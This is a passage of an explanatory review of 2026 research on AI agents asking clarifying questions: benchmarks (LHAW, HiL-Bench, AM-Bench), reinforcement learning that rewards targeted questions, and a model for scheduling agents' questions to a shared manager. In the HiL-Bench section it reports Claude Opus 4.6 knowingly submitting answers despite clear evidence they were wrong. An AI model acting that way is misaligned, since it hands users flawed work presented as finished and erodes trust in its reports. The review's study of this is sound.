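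Pu and colleagues measure efficiency by dividing the gain by the number of questions. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked roughly 14 questions for each additional task it solved and Sonnet asked roughly 6. Among attempts in which the agent asked at least one question, a language-model judge found unnecessary questions in 38% of GPT-5.2's and 8% of Gemini 3 Flash's. It found too few questions in 21% of GPT-5.2's and 31% of Gemini 3 Flash's. The judge's figures exclude attempts with no questions, so they miss the clearest cases of asking too little.

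A sentence about the user changed how often Sonnet asked. The table shows its results in 300 attempts on MCP-Atlas.

| What the instructions said about the user | Questions | Gain in partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Working on other things, but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Sitting with you and waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

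Increasing the number of questions from 124 to 186 added 6.6 points, and the next 80 questions added only 2.3. A designer could therefore limit interruptions with a sentence telling the model that its user is busy, but this model then also stopped asking some of the questions that mattered.

### When the gaps appear during the work

In LHAW, the agent can sometimes spot what is missing by reading the instruction. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks in which most gaps become apparent only after the agent has started. Human annotators altered 150 software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 150 database tasks from BIRD, a collection of questions that a program answers by querying a database. Each task contains three to five gaps, called *blockers*. About 42% are missing facts, such as how short a "quick pit stop" is. Another 36% are ambiguous requests,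 and 22% are contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that names southern ones.

To check that agents had to explore the database to find the gaps, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the text of the database tasks and let it ask questions. It found 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could also explore the database.

A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, stands in for the person. If a question targets one of the gaps, the agent receives the missing information. Otherwise it receives the words "irrelevant question". The researchers then calculate three numbers:

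- *Recall* is the share of a task's gaps that the agent asked about.
- *Precision* is the share of its questions that targeted a gap.
- *Ask-F1* combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent can't get a high Ask-F1 score by asking about everything. If it asks 50 questions and finds four of five gaps, its recall is 80% but its precision is only 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

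The table gives percentages, except in the last column. A task again counts as solved if one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it could ask | Recall | Precision | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 | 1.7 |
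| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 | 1.0 |
| **Software tasks** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 | 4.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 | 56.5 | 1.5 |

The researchers kept only tasks that reference models solved at most 5% of the time without asking. Nearly all of each score in the "could ask" column therefore comes from asking, but these scores were still 51 to 81 points below the models' scores with full information.

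The number of gaps explains part of the shortfall. An agent that finds each gap 61% of the time, independently of the others, would find all four gaps in a task only 14% of the time. In LHAW, by contrast, one or two answers were enough.

The OpenAI models asked few questions, but not because they were more selective. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked more than four times as many questions as GPT-5.3-Codex, and about the same share of them counted as addressing a gap. Asking broadly can waste questions, though. On the same tasks, almost two thirds of Gemini 3.1 Pro's questions did not count as addressing a gap. Part of this is due to strict scoring. The simulated person often says less than a colleague would, rejecting questions that are too general and answering only one part of a question that covers several gaps.

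Trinh and colleagues also found that a model that notices a problem doesn't always ask about it. They examined 20 database attempts in which Claude Opus 4.6 was able to ask questions and either pursued the wrong objective or knowingly submitted bad work. In eight of the 20 (40%), it submitted an answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong. The higher figure they often quote, 45%, comes from attempts in which the model had no way to ask.

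Newer models do better. On an extended leaderboard, GPT-5.5 solved 32% of the software tasks and 27% of the database tasks, up from 1% and 17% for GPT-5.4. Its questions covered 55% of the gaps in the software tasks and 52% in the database tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 15% of the software tasks, up from 9% for its predecessor, and both solved 39% of the database tasks. Because scores can change as much as they did between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, results from early 2026 can't show how well later models ask.

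### When nobody answers

*AM-Bench* covers more combinations of agents, but it estimates what asking would have achieved instead of measuring it. It has 48 tasks, each with a complete version and six versions in which the goal, context or constraints are ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four *harnesses*, the programs that assemble a model's input and carry out its tool calls. This made 20,160 runs. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent finished the task and followed all its rules, including any the researchers had left out of the instructions.

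The agents could ask questions but got no reply. To estimate how much answers would have helped, the researchers replaced the result of every run containing a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the version with complete instructions. Suppose an agent asks in 30% of its attempts, fails all of those, and succeeds 80% of the time with complete instructions. Its estimated gain is 0.3 × 0.8, or 24 percentage points.

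| What was unclear | Measured success | Estimated gain from answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5% | |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.0% | 6.6 points |
| Goal missing | 12.5% | 24.1 points |
| Context ambiguous | 27.8% | 6.6 points |
| Context missing | 19.4% | 9.6 points |
| Constraints ambiguous | 33.7% | 3.1 points |
| Constraints missing | 0.0% | 3.2 points |

The estimate is too high in one respect, because it counts a single question about a minor detail as if the agent had received all the information it lacked. In HiL-Bench, where each answer covered one gap, agents that asked often still failed. But the estimate also leaves out questions an agent might have asked after a first answer led it further into the task.

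The gains for constraints are small in *AM-Bench*, but in LHAW, asking raised success by 29 to 45 points on MCP-Atlas tasks with missing constraints. The two projects use the word differently. In LHAW, constraints include thresholds and filters that determine the right answer, such as what counts as a "top" customer, so an agent has a reason to ask. In *AM-Bench*, they are limits on what the agent may do or read, and an agent can finish its work without learning that a file was off limits. With constraints missing, *AM-Bench* agents completed 77.5% of the tasks and broke a rule in every one of them.

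In *AM-Bench*, the rate at which agents asked for help varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models. The five models asked in 26.6% of runs on average with the harness NullClaw, but in only 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three harnesses. This complicates an explanation from Trinh and colleagues, who attribute poor asking to the models themselves because each model family failed in much the same way on both kinds of task. They ran every model in the same harness, so they couldn't separate the model's effect from the harness's. A developer whose agent rarely asks may be able to change that by changing the harness instead of the model.

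### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues used their tasks to train an open model, Qwen3 32B, by reinforcement learning. The model received a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a new gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also received a reward equal to the share of the task's gaps it had found. The reward did not depend on whether the model solved the task.

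One version of the model was trained on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, and both were tested on 30 new tasks of each kind. Recall, precision and the number of tasks solved all rose when a version was tested on the kind of task it was trained on. Each version also asked better questions on the other kind of task, though these gains were smaller.

The researchers conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve alone. That is possible, but both kinds of task use the same harness and the same simulated person, and every task contains three to five gaps. A model that had only learned to expect several gaps and to phrase questions in a way this person accepts would also improve on both. Telling these explanations apart would require testing the model on tasks where nothing is missing, with a different helper.

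The reward also includes only a small penalty for wasted questions. In a task with four gaps, finding one earns 0.3 immediately and another 0.25 at the end. Five irrelevant questions lose 0.5, so a model that asks five of them for every useful one still earns a small net reward. The trained model still became more precise, but a designer who cares about people's time might choose a larger penalty.

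The helpers in these benchmarks are programs, so answering a question takes them no effort. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Human Tool*, tested an agent with 32 real people, half of whom planned trips while the other half outlined stories. A GPT-4o agent ran the work and asked the participant for ideas, preferences or permission. The researchers report that this produced better results than having the participant direct an ordinary assistant, and that it felt like less effort on the kind of task that AI usually does well. But each participant had set aside 15 minutes for a single task, whereas someone running several agents has to divide their attention.

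### When several agents share one person

At OpenAI, a growing number of researchers run four or more agents at once. By mid-August 2026, agents in its research organization were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every one worked by a person. If several agents stop to ask questions at the same time, someone has to decide which to answer first.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies this question with a mathematical model. In its example, a manager has several purchasing agents, each missing one requirement, such as the latest acceptable delivery date. The requirement may be in the records of earlier orders. In each period, an agent can search those records or do work that doesn't depend on the requirement, such as adding up suppliers' prices. It can also send the manager a question and keep searching or working while it waits. If it finds the answer first, it withdraws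 the question.

In each period, the manager is available with probability a and answers at most one question at a time. Delays, searches, notifications and answers all incur penalties, and a central controller tries to minimize the expected total.

#### When to stop searching

Let p be the probability that the requirement is in the records at all, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

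q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / [1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ].

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search succeeds with probability 0.30. If it fails, the probability that the requirement is there at all drops from 0.6 to 0.43, so the second search succeeds with probability 0.21. If that fails too, the same update lowers the third search's probability of success to 0.14.

The number of failures an agent should accept before asking for help depends on the penalty for interrupting. In one of the researchers' examples, the penalty is 0.1 for a search, 1 for an answer and 1 for each period of delay. The manager is available half the time. If the penalty for a notification is at most 1.5, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits. It should ask after one failure if that penalty is 3, and after three if it is 8. A fixed rule can't suit all these cases, such as the one used by AHCE, a Minecraft system that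 called an expert after more than three failures in a row.

#### Why other work can be a reason to ask early

In the model, an agent can have more reason to ask when it has other work to do. Suppose a notification now costs 1 and the other costs are unchanged. One search is enough to tell whether the requirement is in the records, and there is a 50% chance that it is. The table compares the expected total costs. An agent that asks immediately still searches if the manager is unavailable.

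| | Search first | Ask at once |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | **3.10** | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | **3.55** |

If the agent has no other work, it would only be waiting for the manager, so it may as well search. If it has other work, it can do that work while it waits for the answer, whereas searching would delay it. The advantage is small here, and the chance that the manager has to answer rises from 50% to 75%. The advantage also holds only when p is between 0.42 and 0.525, given these costs. When Wang and colleagues allowed repeated searches, an extra period of work raised the expected number of answers in at least 88% of the settings they examined.

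This argument for asking early differs from the one in the timing study by Gulati and colleagues, where late answers lost value because agents had already built on a wrong assumption. Agents in this model never act on an assumption, so they have no work to redo.

#### Why agents can't be ranked one by one

A simple way to order the questions would be to give each task a score, based on its urgency and the chance of finding the answer in the records, and to have the manager answer the highest score. Wang and colleagues prove that no such score is always right. Their counterexample has three tasks with no other work left, and a manager who is always available:

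- Task A is urgent, with a delay cost of 4 per period, and a search will probably succeed (75%).
- Task B has a delay cost of 1, and a search will probably fail (10%).
- Task C has a delay cost of 0.5, and only the manager can help.

| Tasks waiting | Expected cost if the manager answers A first | If the manager answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | **6.100** | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | **7.360** |

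With only tasks A and B, the manager should answer A, the urgent one, first while B's agent searches. Adding task C reverses the order. If the manager answers A first, B and C will probably both still need an answer. If the manager answers B first, A's agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, which leaves the manager free for C. A and B are the same in both cases, so a score calculated from them alone can't produce both orders.

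The researchers therefore propose a rule that also accounts for pairs of tasks. It calculates the penalty for each task if it had its own manager, and then how much the combined penalty for each pair would rise if the two tasks shared one. Suppose two tasks with delay penalties of 4 and 1 per period both need the manager, who is available half the time. The less urgent task waits an extra two periods on average, so sharing adds 2. The rule sums these figures to estimate the future penalty for each possible decision and picks the decision with the lowest estimate.

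#### Results on 864 synthetic cases

Wang and colleagues tested the rule on 864 artificial sets of three or four tasks, small enough to calculate the best possible decisions exactly.

| Rule | Average cost above the optimum | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise rule | 0.07% | 1.9% |
| The same method without the cost of sharing | 1.24% | 21% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 236% |
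| Finish other work, search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 331% |

Most of the improvement over the simple rules comes from properly weighing searches against questions for each agent. Taking the shared manager into account saved another 1.1% on average, and much more in a few cases. This extra saving grows with the number of agents, rising from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48 in simulations of larger groups.

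The researchers also had a language model, gpt-6.1-sol, carry out purchasing tasks while each rule decided when to search or ask. The pairwise rule had the lowest average cost in all four settings, though it tied with two other rules in one. When the manager was rarely available and searches were expensive, it saved an average of 11.2% compared with the version that ignores sharing, but the saving varied widely across the ten sets of tasks, with a standard deviation of 27.2%.

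All these results assume that the manager's answers and successful searches are always correct. The model also gives the controller the values of p, α and a, which a real system would have to estimate. On a subset of the synthetic cases, underestimating the manager's availability by 0.2 raised the average excess cost to 0.74% and the largest to 10.3%.

The model also assumes that every agent knows exactly what it is missing and never proceeds on a guess, which is harder for today's agents to meet. A controller can only schedule questions that agents raise, and on the software tasks in HiL-Bench, GPT-5.5 was the only one of ten models that asked about more than half the gaps.
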